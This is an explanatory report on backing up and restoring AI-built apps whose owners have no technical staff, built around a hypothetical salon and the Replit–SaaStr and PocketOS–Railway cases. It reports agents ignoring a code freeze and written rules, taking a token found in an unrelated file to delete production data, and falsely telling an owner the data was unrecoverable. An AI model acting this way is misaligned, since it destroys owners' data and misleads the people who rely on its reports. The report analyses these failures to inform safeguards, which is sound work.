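# Backups, restoration and accountability for AI-operated software when no technical staff remain

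## What keeping software running involves

Since about 2025, people who cannot program have been able to own working software. They describe what they want in ordinary language, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files, code or data) writes the program. Many of them use an app-building platform, a service such as Replit or Lovable that turns the description into a running app and usually hosts it. People call this vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025 for programming in which the developer accepts AI-written code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) describes how the term has since spread to people with little programming knowledge, who may have trouble finding the weaknesses in their own apps.

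An app still needs attention after the agent has finished building it. Data can disappear, a payment service can change its rules, or the card that pays for the hosting can expire. Someone has to notice the failure, and if data is lost, someone must have kept a copy and know how to restore it. In a company with technical staff, this is a recognised job. Many owners of AI-built apps (the people or businesses that the software belongs to and serves) employ nobody to do it.

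### The parts of an app

The owner of a hypothetical dog-grooming salon with four employees had an agent build a booking app over a weekend. Customers pick a time, upload their dog's vaccination certificate and pay a $10 deposit. The app texts them a reminder the day before. It has at least five parts, although the owner sees it as one thing with one web address. A copy of one part does not contain the others.

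The code is the set of instructions the agent wrote, such as how to draw the calendar and when to send the text. Programmers and platforms usually keep earlier versions, so an old one is normally easy to get back.

The production database holds the live records of real customers, appointments and deposits, unlike a development copy, which is used for testing. It changes with every booking, and the owner cannot regenerate it by asking the agent again. An agent can destroy it by running the wrong command, as Replit's agent did in July 2025 on a project of the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies.

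The vaccination certificates are usually stored outside the database. Supabase, a hosting provider (a company whose machines run an app or store its data), keeps uploaded files in separate storage and only a description of each file in the database. Supabase's customer guide, *Database Backups*, warns that database backups leave out the files themselves, so restoring an old backup does not recover files deleted since it was made. After a restoration, the salon's app could list a certificate for every dog but be unable to open any of them.

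The salon's app also needs its access tokens, which are stored credentials that let a program act on an account without a person logging in. It has one for the card processor and another for the texting service, and a rebuilt app without them will show the calendar but take no deposits and send no texts. The tokens need a copy separate from the backup, for instance in a password manager, because a thief who stole a backup containing them would also get into the accounts. Supabase leaves some database passwords out of its daily backups for security reasons, so whoever restores the data must set them again.

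Hosting consists of the account, settings and web address through which the rest of the software reaches customers. The owner needs a copy of these less than a written record of the hosting company, the login and the payment card. The provider's own backups offer limited protection, because deleting a Supabase project, for example, also permanently deletes its backups. Only a backup kept under a different account or with another provider, where the agent's credentials cannot delete it, would survive.

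### What a backup gives back

A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Supabase takes a daily backup for customers on its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans, and Pro customers can go back seven days. Suppose the salon is on the Pro plan and the backup runs at midnight. At 5 p.m. on Friday the owner asks the agent to tidy up duplicate bookings, and it deletes every appointment instead. The latest good copy is 17 hours old. If customers made 30 bookings in that time, all 30 are gone from the app, though the card processor still has a record of $300 in deposits. If the agent had deleted the appointments at 11:59 p.m., the salon would have lost almost 24 hours of bookings, the worst case for a daily backup that works.

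Point-in-time recovery reduces the amount of data lost in a restore. The provider keeps regular snapshots and a continuous record of every change. To restore, it loads a snapshot and replays the changes up to a moment the owner picks, such as 4:59 p.m. Supabase saves the record every two minutes by default, and sooner when the database is busy, so a customer should lose at most two minutes of data. Being able to go back seven days costs $100 a month, and twenty-eight days costs $400, but the owner has to know to buy this option. It replaces the ordinary daily backups, and the owner cannot download the new backups from the dashboard. Anyone who wants an independent copy then has to make one with a command-line tool, which is the kind of technical work this owner hoped to avoid.

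The calculations so far apply when somebody notices at once. But the owner might not open the calendar until 9 a.m. on Monday, after customers have kept booking online all weekend.

| Backup method | Data lost if the owner restores on Friday at 5 p.m. | Data lost if the owner restores on Monday at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup at midnight | 17 hours | 81 hours |
| Point-in-time recovery | 2 minutes at most | 64 hours |

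The backups from Saturday, Sunday and Monday all contain the deletion, so the owner has to go back to the one from the start of Friday, and a plain restore would also erase the weekend's bookings. A skilled person would load the old data into a separate project and copy the missing appointments across. Supabase offers this kind of restore to paying customers with the right type of backup, and advises them to switch off any automatic jobs in the new project that act on the outside world. Otherwise the salon's customers might get every reminder twice. The owner also has to act before the last good backup is discarded. If seven daily backups are kept, that happens when the eighth arrives at midnight the following Thursday night, six days and seven hours after the deletion.

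Code rollback is a separate operation, though its name can cause confusion. It returns the program to an earlier version and may leave the data unchanged. If the agent had only broken the booking page, going back to Thursday's version would fix it in minutes. But the agent deleted the appointments, so the salon's calendar would still be empty after the rollback. The University of Cambridge's *Backups and Restoring Data*, a handbook for the university's own software team, makes a similar distinction for the system that stores its code. Users can restore an earlier version of a file immediately and lose nothing, but recovering the whole system after a disaster takes about 15 hours and could lose up to a day of changes. The handbook tells staff to use the whole-system figures when planning for disasters.

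An owner can decide how much protection to buy without understanding the technology, by choosing two numbers. The first, the recovery point objective, is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that the owner is prepared to lose. NIST's *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines it equivalently as the point in time to which data must be restored after an outage. The salon owner might accept losing a day, since she could phone her regulars and rebuild the calendar. If she will accept losing only an hour, a nightly backup is inadequate, however reliably it runs.

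The recovery time objective is the longest she is prepared to wait for service to return. Cambridge's figure for an ordinary database is 30 minutes, counted from when someone starts the recovery. Its handbook treats the time to detect a failure as a minor part of the total. That is reasonable for a team with technical staff, but at the salon 64 hours passed before anyone started the recovery.

### Who does the work

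Keeping the app running mainly means monitoring it, backing it up and restoring it. In a firm with technical staff, a system administrator or a developer on call does this, often without the rest of the company noticing. The Cambridge team keeps at least seven automatic backups of each database and also exports the data on a schedule to a separate cloud project. To restore from an export, staff delete the existing databases, recreate them under the same names, import the data and, for many services, set up users and access rights again. The team also runs another type of database, in which an import overwrites any live record that the export also contains and leaves the others untouched. Someone who mixed up the two procedures could do further damage. Even this team lists one recovery time as unconfirmed until it carries out a restore test, a trial recovery that checks whether the backup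 works.

At the salon, each of these duties can end up with nobody responsible for it. Monitoring lapses because the agent works only when someone gives it a task, and automatic warnings go to an email address that the owner set up on the first weekend and never reads. Backing up lapses because the owner assumes the platform does it, when the platform may do it only on a more expensive plan, or may back up the database but not the certificates. Nobody takes on restoring until it is needed. The owner then has to choose among seven backups, which she has never done before, while facing a notice that the app will go offline and calls from customers asking about their appointments.

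It helps to separate who can act, who has agreed to act and who bears the loss. On that Friday, the owner can log in and start a restore, the agent may have a token that lets it do the same, and the provider's engineers control the machines. The provider has agreed to make the copies its plan describes. Supabase also says its team regularly monitors the status of backups, but that doesn't include checking the salon's calendar. Nobody has agreed to watch for an empty calendar or to check that the app works after a restore. The salon bears the loss, in double bookings and refunds, as do its customers, unless a contract or a law moves it to someone else.

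On paper, each service at Cambridge has a Service Owner who approves its recovery objectives and is accountable for them, with a review at least once a year. Companies that let employees build with AI are often less clear about who is accountable. Retool's *Inside the State of AI Governance* (2026), a survey of 307 technology and security chiefs by a company that sells app-building software, asked who is accountable for incidents with AI-generated tools. Engineering leadership was the answer for 32%, and the person or team that built the tool for 23%. Another 34% said it depends and 10% had not defined it, so roughly 44% had no clear default. About half knew of no production incident from such a tool but could not rule one out. One respondent said that when anyone can make a tool in an afternoon, "nobody signs up to maintain it". All of these companies had at least 50 employees and a technology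 or security chief. At the salon, the owner is accountable, but she cannot carry out the repair.

### How owners come to have no technical staff

Some people build software alone from the start. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school teacher with no software background who made an app for managing school trips and had to find and correct several of the AI's mistakes. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) offers guidance to medical staff who want to build digital health tools without technical training.

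Although examples are easy to find, reliable totals are not, because most of the figures come from companies that sell the tools. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on its platform describe their roles as non-technical, a group that includes designers and founders who may know some code. It also reports 720 million monthly visits to what they have built. According to The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees*, users had created more than 50 million projects and were starting about a million a week, though nobody has independently audited Lovable's user data.

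Only some of those projects are likely to be running apps. Replit's chief executive told Poyar (2025), for *Inside Replit's path to $100M ARR*, that the company's agent had made more than two million apps in six months, of which 100,000, or about one in twenty, were live and in use. That ratio is old and comes from a different platform, but if it held for Lovable, about 2.5 million of those projects would be live, and someone would have to look after their databases.

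The most useful survey on this point is Zapier's *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, which covered about 800 US employees who had built or deployed something with AI coding apps. Of these, 34% had neither taken college programming courses nor worked as developers. Within that group, 56% were making things for customers or the public, and 54% said most or all of their tools were still in use. Zapier sells to these people, but the results suggest that outsiders now depend on a good deal of software whose makers could not repair it by hand. Emergent (2026), an app-building platform, claims from 300 interviews that a third of small business owners have built their own software. The true share would be lower if Emergent found many of the interviewees among its own users.

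Other owners are in firms that do have technical staff. A sales or finance department may build a tool without telling the IT team, which then can't back it up because it doesn't know the tool exists. In *The build vs. buy shift*, McKeon reports on a late-2025 survey of 817 builders, including Retool customers. In the previous year, 60% had built software outside IT's oversight, and a quarter did so frequently. Only 36% of all respondents were software engineers or developers. The technology chiefs in Retool's other survey seem aware of the problem, since just 5% were very confident that they could see every internal tool in their company.

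A third group of firms had a technical person but lost them because the developer resigned, a freelancer's contract ended, or the owner decided that an agent could do the work for less. Direct counts of such firms are hard to find, and the nearest figures measure something slightly different. In a survey by the software company Bitrix24, reported in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Российские предприниматели начали писать софт без программистов* (2026), 80% of entrepreneurs and managers who build with AI said that it had replaced a developer for them. *Small business owners are ditching web developers for AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 53% of small business owners now create websites themselves with AI, saving an average of $850. A plain website may have no customer database, so fewer than 53% face the salon's problem.

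Many small firms never had technical staff. In Hungary, 32.9% of enterprises employed IT specialists in 2025, according to the Hungarian Central Statistical Office. *Built to Last* (2026), a survey of 733 US businesses by the vendor Rightworks, found that 53% manage their IT entirely in-house. Three quarters of the businesses surveyed had fewer than ten people. At that size, "in-house" can mean the owner or an untrained employee, who handles key security tasks at 52% of small and medium-sized US firms, according to a survey by the security start-up Guardz reported in MSSP Alert's *SMBs Under Attack and Unprepared; MSSPs, MSPs Can Help*.

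Most firms say they make backups. The share was 71% in the Rightworks survey, and Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) found that 79% of EU businesses copied data to a separate location or to the cloud in 2024. But these questions were about a firm's data in general, so the salon owner could truthfully answer yes if she backed up her accounts and payroll files but not the booking app.

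## Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app on Replit without a developer. The app was for SaaStr's community and held records of executives and their companies. Replit's agent then deleted the live database and wrongly told him that the data was unrecoverable.

Lemkin knew more about software than the salon owner does. He invests in software companies, and in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, he recalled that the first rule his technology chief taught him was never to touch the production database. But the agent was his only engineer on this project.

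### How the agent deleted the data

According to SaaStr, the app had a single database, so the preview version, where Lemkin and the agent tried out changes, used the same records as the live app. It had not occurred to Lemkin that a platform would work that way.

During the project he ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent kept making changes, so he repeated the order, eleven times in capital letters. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries returned no results. It responded by running destructive commands, which affected the live data because there was only one database. The app lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

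When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reported. Neither answer is good evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. In another message, which Fortune quoted, the agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", though the project was nine days old. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot determine why the agent ran those commands.

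### Why the written freeze did not hold

The language model inside an agent generates each command from text that includes the owner's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. An order to freeze is part of that text. It makes a destructive command less likely, and capital letters may help a little, but no other part of the system checks the command against the order. The database checks only whether the login has permission to run the command. The agent's login had that permission, so the deletion went through just as it would have if Lemkin had asked for it.

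A technical limit restricts the agent's permissions. If the agent's login can only read the production database, the agent may still generate a command to delete every executive's record, but the database will reject it. This works even if the model has lost track of the instruction or misread the situation. A separate development database gives similar protection, because the agent can wipe its test records without affecting the real ones. These limits are somewhat inconvenient, because legitimate changes to live data have to be made another way.

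Lemkin had no such limit to switch on. According to SaaStr's account, a true freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit at the time, and this was a problem on all vibe-coding platforms. An owner who types "do not touch the customer records" into a chat is making a request, and the agent's agreement is not evidence that anything enforces it.

### The false report about recovery

After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Vanlightly, a software engineer who wrote about the case, stressed that Lemkin got his data back by going against the agent's advice. A Fast Company article, quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, instead credits Replit with the recovery, but nobody disputes that the data came back.

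Replit had announced the rollback function two months earlier in *May 16, 2025* (2025), a list of that week's new features that includes "time travel" through a project's history. Soto (2025) explained how it worked in *Replit App History*, written on behalf of Neon, which hosted Replit's databases. Replit saved a checkpoint, or restorable version of the project, whenever the agent finished a significant piece of work. Neon kept a history of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit asked Neon for the database as it stood at the checkpoint, replaced the current one with it and restored the matching code.

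According to SaaStr, the agent made the mistake partly because it lacked access to Replit's documentation. The agent gave a confident answer without having the relevant facts.

For an owner who cannot check, a false report that deleted data is unrecoverable is more dangerous than the deletion itself. With a working rollback, a deletion means a lost afternoon, but an owner who believes the data is gone stops looking for it, and the loss can become permanent when the rollback history expires. The salon owner would probably start phoning customers and re-entering their appointments from old text messages. If she doubted the report, she would most likely ask the agent, since she has no other technical adviser.

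Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim. He also had a large audience on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered him publicly after Replit staff had worked through the weekend. The salon owner could expect neither the audience nor the response. Controlled tests are needed to measure how often agents make false reports like this, because a single case cannot show it.

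Some observers thought the affair was overblown. The Stack called it "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". On this view, the "production" system was just a pet project, and Lemkin could have found the rollback feature in Replit's quick-start guide, which stated that it reversed database changes. The Fast Company article also argued that this was not a catastrophic software failure, and that the main risk was users misunderstanding what agents can do.

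They are right that the damage came to some lost time and a bad scare. The argument from the quick-start guide is weaker. It assumes that an owner who has just been told by the agent that recovery is impossible will look for a document that contradicts it. People choose these platforms largely to avoid reading technical documentation, and in this case even the agent had no access to it.

### What Replit changed

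Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun to give each app separate development and production databases. A machine-written summary on Plushcap of a Replit post from May 2025 already lists this separation as a coming feature, which suggests that the incident sped up existing plans. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature as a beta release.

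Replit soon made other repairs. On 1 August it gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart (Replit, 2025). A week later it added "rollback suggestions" (Replit, 2025). It also introduced Plan Mode, in which an owner can discuss ideas with the agent without any change to the code (Replit blog post, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur). SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would be an enforced freeze, since the agent can make changes again as soon as the owner leaves the mode.

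Existing apps took longer to get separate development and production databases. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's user forum, an owner with live customers describes finding the app's only database labelled "Development" and asks, "Is it not actually production data?" Another user replied that the label had appeared before the databases were separated. As of late 2026, Replit's *Development and production databases*, a guide for owners, still explains how to check whether an older app "may still use a legacy setup" with one shared database. The check involves comparing two connection addresses, which few owners without training would think to do.

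For apps with separate development and production databases, the protection is now technically enforced. The agent reads production data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date, and cannot change the original. It can still alter the structure of the development database, for example by adding or removing a column (one field across all the records in a table). Replit applies those changes to production when the owner publishes the app. It first flags any that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy and waits for the owner's approval.

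So an agent can no longer delete live data directly, as it did to Lemkin, but it can prepare a change that deletes live data once the owner approves it. For example, if the agent renames a column and the owner does not confirm at publishing that this is a rename, Replit drops the old column and everything in it. The last safeguard is then the judgement of the owner, who may not know what a database column is.

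The separation also means that the rollback button would no longer restore live data. It restored Lemkin's in 2025 because his live and test data were in the same place.

| | Code | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback in July 2025 | Restored | Restored | Restored, because it was the same database |
| Rollback in June 2026 | Restored | Restored only if the owner ticked a box | Not restored |
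| Rollback in December 2026 | Restored | Restored | Not restored |

The middle row comes from a guide in which Replit also promised that "you never have to worry about losing your work". An owner who relied on coverage of Lemkin's case would now misunderstand how Replit's rollback works. An owner who moved to Lovable could use rollback to restore only code.

### Replit's recovery tools in late 2026

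Replit's data-recovery guide describes two recovery tools specifically for production data. One is point-in-time recovery, which is on from the moment Replit creates the database. By default, it can restore the database to any second in the last seven days. Customers on the Pro, Teams and Enterprise plans can extend that period to 28 days. Any customer can also shorten it to as little as six hours or switch recovery off, which is tempting because the history counts towards the storage bill. A customer who moves down to the cheaper Core plan keeps at most seven days of history.

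The other tool is a daily backup, which Replit introduced more than a year after the incident (*September 4, 2026*, 2026). It is available only on paid plans, and the owner has to turn it on by choosing how long to keep the copies. Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without access, and Replit skips the daily backup while the database is archived. This is usually harmless, since an unused database does not change, but a seasonal business that keeps seven days of backups could reopen after a long closure with no daily copy until the next scheduled backup.

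Both tools keep their copies on Replit's service, so neither gives the owner an independent copy. If she removes the production database by mistake, she has seven days to ask Replit support to recover it before Replit deletes it permanently.

### Restoring the salon's data

Suppose the salon's app runs on Replit with the default settings. Each dog's record has a "notes" field, where the groomers note allergies and biting. On Friday afternoon the owner asks the agent to rename it "care notes", and at 5 p.m. she publishes the update. Replit warns her that the update could remove data and asks her to confirm the rename. She doesn't understand the question, leaves the rename unconfirmed and approves the update. At 9 a.m. on Monday a groomer opens a record and finds the field empty, as it is for all 150 dogs. Customers have made 40 bookings since Friday.

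The notes still exist in the database's history. To get them back, the owner has to make six decisions.

1. **Which tool to use.** The agent's chat shows a "Rollback here" button beside Friday's checkpoint, and it looks like the answer. It would restore the code and the test data and leave the real notes missing. She has to know that her customers' data is in the production database, whose recovery tools are under the advanced settings of a separate screen.

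2. **Whether the history goes back far enough.** The default seven days include Friday. If someone had cut the period to one day to save money, the notes would already be out of reach, and lengthening it now would not bring them back.

3. **Which moment to return to.** The damage happened when she published the update on Friday, not when the groomer noticed it on Monday. Replit lets her look at the database as it was at a chosen time without changing anything, so she can try 4:55 p.m. on Friday and see whether the notes are there.

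4. **Whether to restore at all.** This is the decision that could cost her most. A restore would erase the 40 bookings made since Friday. Afterwards she could go back to a still earlier time, but not forward again to Monday. For 150 dogs she would do better to leave the database as it is, read the old notes in the history view and type them into the new field by hand. That means switching on manual editing of production data, which has its own risks, but she keeps the bookings. With 15,000 records she would have to restore, and she would need to save a list of the weekend's bookings first.

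5. **Whether the code still matches.** After a restore, the database would have the old field name while the published app looked for the new one, and pages that show the notes would probably fail. She would have to roll the code back to a checkpoint from before the rename and publish again. Replit's guide explains this, but the restore does not do it for her.

6. **When the job is finished.** She should open several records, make a test booking and, if she restored, re-enter the weekend's appointments and compare them with the card processor's list of deposits. A successful restore shows only that the database has returned to the time she picked.

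The agent could help with much of this because it can now read Replit's documentation and a copy of the live data. It would be a better guide than the one Lemkin had, but she should check the history herself before accepting any answer that the notes are gone.

If she had switched off point-in-time recovery and kept only daily backups, a restore would lose Friday's bookings as well. Replit keeps the current data when a customer restores a daily backup, but the customer needs help from Replit's support staff to get it back.

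### Who is responsible under Replit's terms

In a table that divides duties between itself and its customers, Replit takes responsibility for backing up the code of published apps and the contents of the databases it manages. This commitment does not mention uploaded files, such as the salon's vaccination certificates, and it would not cover a database that the owner connected from another company.

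Under the same table, the customer is responsible for reviewing the agent's code, approving its sensitive actions, monitoring the app for errors, configuring the tools Replit provides and handling incidents that begin in the customer's own app or data. In the example, then, Replit must have Friday's data available. The owner was responsible for approving the action that deleted the notes, and is responsible for noticing that they are gone and choosing how to recover them.

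The contract is vaguer than the documentation in the table. A copy of Replit's Commercial Agreement dated 26 February 2026 (Replit, 2026) does not make anyone responsible for backups, and mentions them only in a clause that lets Replit copy and back up the customer's content. Replit provides the platform "as is", but warrants that it will perform materially in accordance with its documentation. A business that lost data because Replit failed to keep the promised history could argue that Replit had broken that warranty. The argument would not help the salon owner, because the platform did exactly what the documentation describes when she left the rename unconfirmed.

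Even a successful claim would recover little, because the agreement limits Replit's liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident and excludes lost profits and business interruption. If the salon paid $25 a month, it could recover at most $300, equal to the deposits on 30 bookings. Replit provides standard support only through web tickets, and the agreement sets no response time.

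An owner who signed up as a private individual may be in a worse position. According to *Personal non-commercial use restriction* in ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' contracts, Replit's consumer terms cover personal and non-commercial use, so using them to run a salon may be a breach. The wording archived in *Limitation on all categories of damages* excludes liability even for direct damages, as far as the law allows. Since 3 August 2026 the terms have required individual arbitration instead of a court case or class action, unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

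Masad offered Lemkin a refund. Under the 2026 Commercial Agreement, a customer who lost data through Replit's fault could not count on much more.

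## Deleted data on Railway in 2026

Replit both wrote Lemkin's app and stored its data. Many owners use one company's agent to write their software and pay another company to host it, so the agent needs access to the hosting account. Railway, a hosting provider with about three million users, spent its first five years building for engineers. Many of its newer customers come to it through an agent and have a much wider range of experience, Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an article on the company's blog.

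In April and May 2026, several Railway customers lost production databases and asked the company for help. PocketOS, a small software firm, got its data back in about two days. Another customer had run the same command as PocketOS's agent eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane knew far more about hosting than the salon owner does. He had given the agent written rules, including one against running destructive commands unless he asked for them.

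On Friday 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it found that some login details did not match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Crane posted on X the next day, the agent chose to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk space on which Railway stores a service's data. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an access token in an unrelated file. It then sent one deletion command to Railway's API, which lets programs give instructions to the company's systems. The command deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

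The agent later wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. As in Lemkin's case, the agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause. The sequence of events is better established, because Crane has since shown the session log, his rules file and the file with the token on camera, according to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Railway offers tokens with different scopes, or limits on what they can reach. Crane's was an account token, which covers everything the customer has on Railway. A workspace token covers one team's projects, and a project token covers a single project or a single environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to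 pick".

Crane's complaint that "every token is effectively root", or all-powerful, was therefore wrong. But he had also asked for tokens limited to particular operations, and Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token of that kind. A token confined to staging would have stopped the agent, but PocketOS presumably needed to change web addresses on its live system, and a token confined to production could probably still have deleted the production volume.

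The command would have done less harm if issued from the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway applied a soft delete there, which the customer could undo within 48 hours, but the API deleted the volume immediately. When Railway introduced the 48-hour period in *Changelog #0252* (2025), it told customers that a deleted volume "won't vanish instantly" and did not mention an exception for the API.

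### Two accounts of the same backups

Crane alerted Railway on X within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He had learned that Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so the backups had apparently disappeared too. He restored the newest copy he could find, which was three months old.

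Railway described the situation differently a few days later. Abdelwahab wrote that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who have never set up their own, in case of hardware failure, natural disaster or the loss of a data centre. The API command had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Cooper said his team did it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

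| | Crane, on Saturday | Railway, the following week |
|---|---|---|
| Backups on the volume | Deleted with it | Looked unavailable in the dashboard |
| Copies elsewhere | Unknown to him, apart from the old backup | Offsite disaster backups |
| Newest data available | Three months old | The whole database |
| Speed of recovery | No answer after 30 hours | 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane connected |

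The two accounts are compatible, because Crane described what a customer could see and Railway described what its engineers could reach. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the engineers used, or why nobody told Crane about the disaster backups in the first 30 hours. Cooper's figure of 30 minutes covers only the repair. PocketOS worked without its recent data for about two days because the dashboard gave customers no way to restore it.

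On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were, because the restored copy lacked every reservation from the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the payment histories held by Stripe, a card processor. Some of the newer firms were missing from the database, although Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Railway's recovery presumably spared him most of this work, but someone would still have had to merge any changes made over the weekend with the recovered data.

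These firms had chosen neither Railway nor Cursor, and could not have repaired PocketOS's software. They worked that day from records that other companies happened to hold. The records were incomplete, but the firms could read them without access to Railway.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor, whose advertised "Destructive Guardrails" had not stopped the command. He blamed Railway's design more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a full-permission token, attributing both the agent and the token to Crane. Abdelwahab, though, accepted that Railway had to fix the missing undo period and the confusing choice of tokens. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have responded publicly in the days after the deletion (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's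 entire database*, 2026).

Many readers blamed Crane. "You are responsible for your system," one commented on the first Tom's Hardware article. The blogger genxjamerican made the case in more detail in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*. Crane had picked the only token type with access to everything, although narrower ones existed. Railway's documentation described its backup feature as still under development, so a careful founder would have kept the database somewhere more reliable. The blogger also objected to letting one tool write code, review it and change the systems it runs on.

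ServiceNow blamed the setup around the model, which had an unlimited token, no separation between staging and production, and no confirmation step. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Railway's own fixes support much of it.

Crane could have limited the damage with a narrower token or a recent copy held elsewhere, and Railway had documented the weakness of its backups. But the salon owner does not know enough to take these precautions. Her agent would probably create the token, choose its scope and save it in a file, and she would never see the relevant page of Railway's documentation. Railway closed the gap in its API within a week, which protected even customers who had never heard of a token. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but said he was still "extremely bullish" on AI.

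### The same command eleven days earlier

On 13 April 2026 a customer was trying to repair a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer meant to delete one of them but deleted the wrong one, which held the production data, through the API with the same command that PocketOS's agent later used. The post does not mention an agent.

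The customer asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup from its own infrastructure. Sam-a, whose posts carry an employee badge, replied that the API deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard. Sam-a did not mention disaster backups. A bot later marked the question as solved because nobody had written anything more.

If Railway was already keeping disaster backups for every customer, it probably had a copy of this volume too. Perhaps sam-a did not know about the copies, or Railway did not then use them to correct customers' mistakes, or the volume was too new to have one. It is not clear from the exchange which explanation is right. The PocketOS case differs, as far as is visible from outside, in that an agent ran the command, Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and the chief executive took up the case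 himself.

### Tables deleted inside a working database

In May a customer posting as docrocket-mad asked for the same help with a different kind of loss, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer ran the database for a children's science education franchise in Atlantic Canada. A command had deleted all the database's tables, which held the franchise's bookings, customer details and financial records. The customer wrote to Railway about 20 minutes later and did not say who or what had issued the command.

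A support bot opened the question to the public, with a $20 reward for a solution. The first person to answer wrote that unless the customer had their own backups, "there's nothing Railway can do". The customer then cited Abdelwahab's article and asked for a disaster copy like the one that had apparently saved PocketOS.

The second answer depended on the difference between infrastructure and the database. PocketOS's agent had damaged the infrastructure by deleting a volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that. The franchise's volume was intact and its database program was running normally. The program had carried out a valid command from an authorized user, and Railway could not reverse individual commands.

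This answer may not have come from Railway. The reply has no name or badge, and it refers to Railway in the third person. Community members also answer questions on the forum, including the helpers described in Railway's *The Conductor Program*. But brody, who has an employee badge in another thread, Railway's *New community moderators*, marked the question as solved, so an employee seems at least to have left the answer in place.

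The distinction is sensible because restoring a deleted volume does no harm. If tables disappear from a working database, the hosting provider cannot tell whether the customer meant to delete them, and restoring an old copy of the whole volume would also erase whatever customers had added since that copy was made.

However, it does not fully answer the request. The franchise wanted a copy of the volume, and any copy made before the accident would have contained the tables. If Railway updates its disaster backups continuously, the deletion would have reached them almost immediately, leaving nothing to recover. If it takes periodic snapshots, the bookings were probably still there, and Railway was choosing which accidents to help with. The command was valid, but that does not distinguish this case from PocketOS's, where Abdelwahab wrote that the agent's request was authenticated and that the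 API had honoured it like any other. The April customer had also lost a whole volume, which counted as an infrastructure loss, and still got no copy.

The franchise had one advantage over the salon. Its representative had saved the database's files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the records from the database's log of changes. The salon owner would not know that the log existed, and her agent's first attempt at a repair might well be to restart the database.

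Railway's bot later gave similar refusals in plainer terms. In August it replied, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." In *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, jguilhermesl (2026) describes losing every business table that month while using a tool that prepares changes to a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database that it can wipe, and someone had given it the address of the production database. The customer in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* had done the same with a live business's database. In September pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, found a course provider's tables empty, with no known cause. The bot confirmed that the volume was healthy and treated that as grounds for refusing.

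### When the customer says an agent did it

Two other customers did blame agents. One of them, denseflux, wrote in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* that they had asked an agent to install an extra program beside a production app. The post does not make clear which company's agent it was. The agent created a new database for the program but then connected the program to the production database, which the program overwrote. The customer expected to spend hours or days retyping the records. Railway's bot treated the agent's mistake as a user-initiated action and declined to restore the data.

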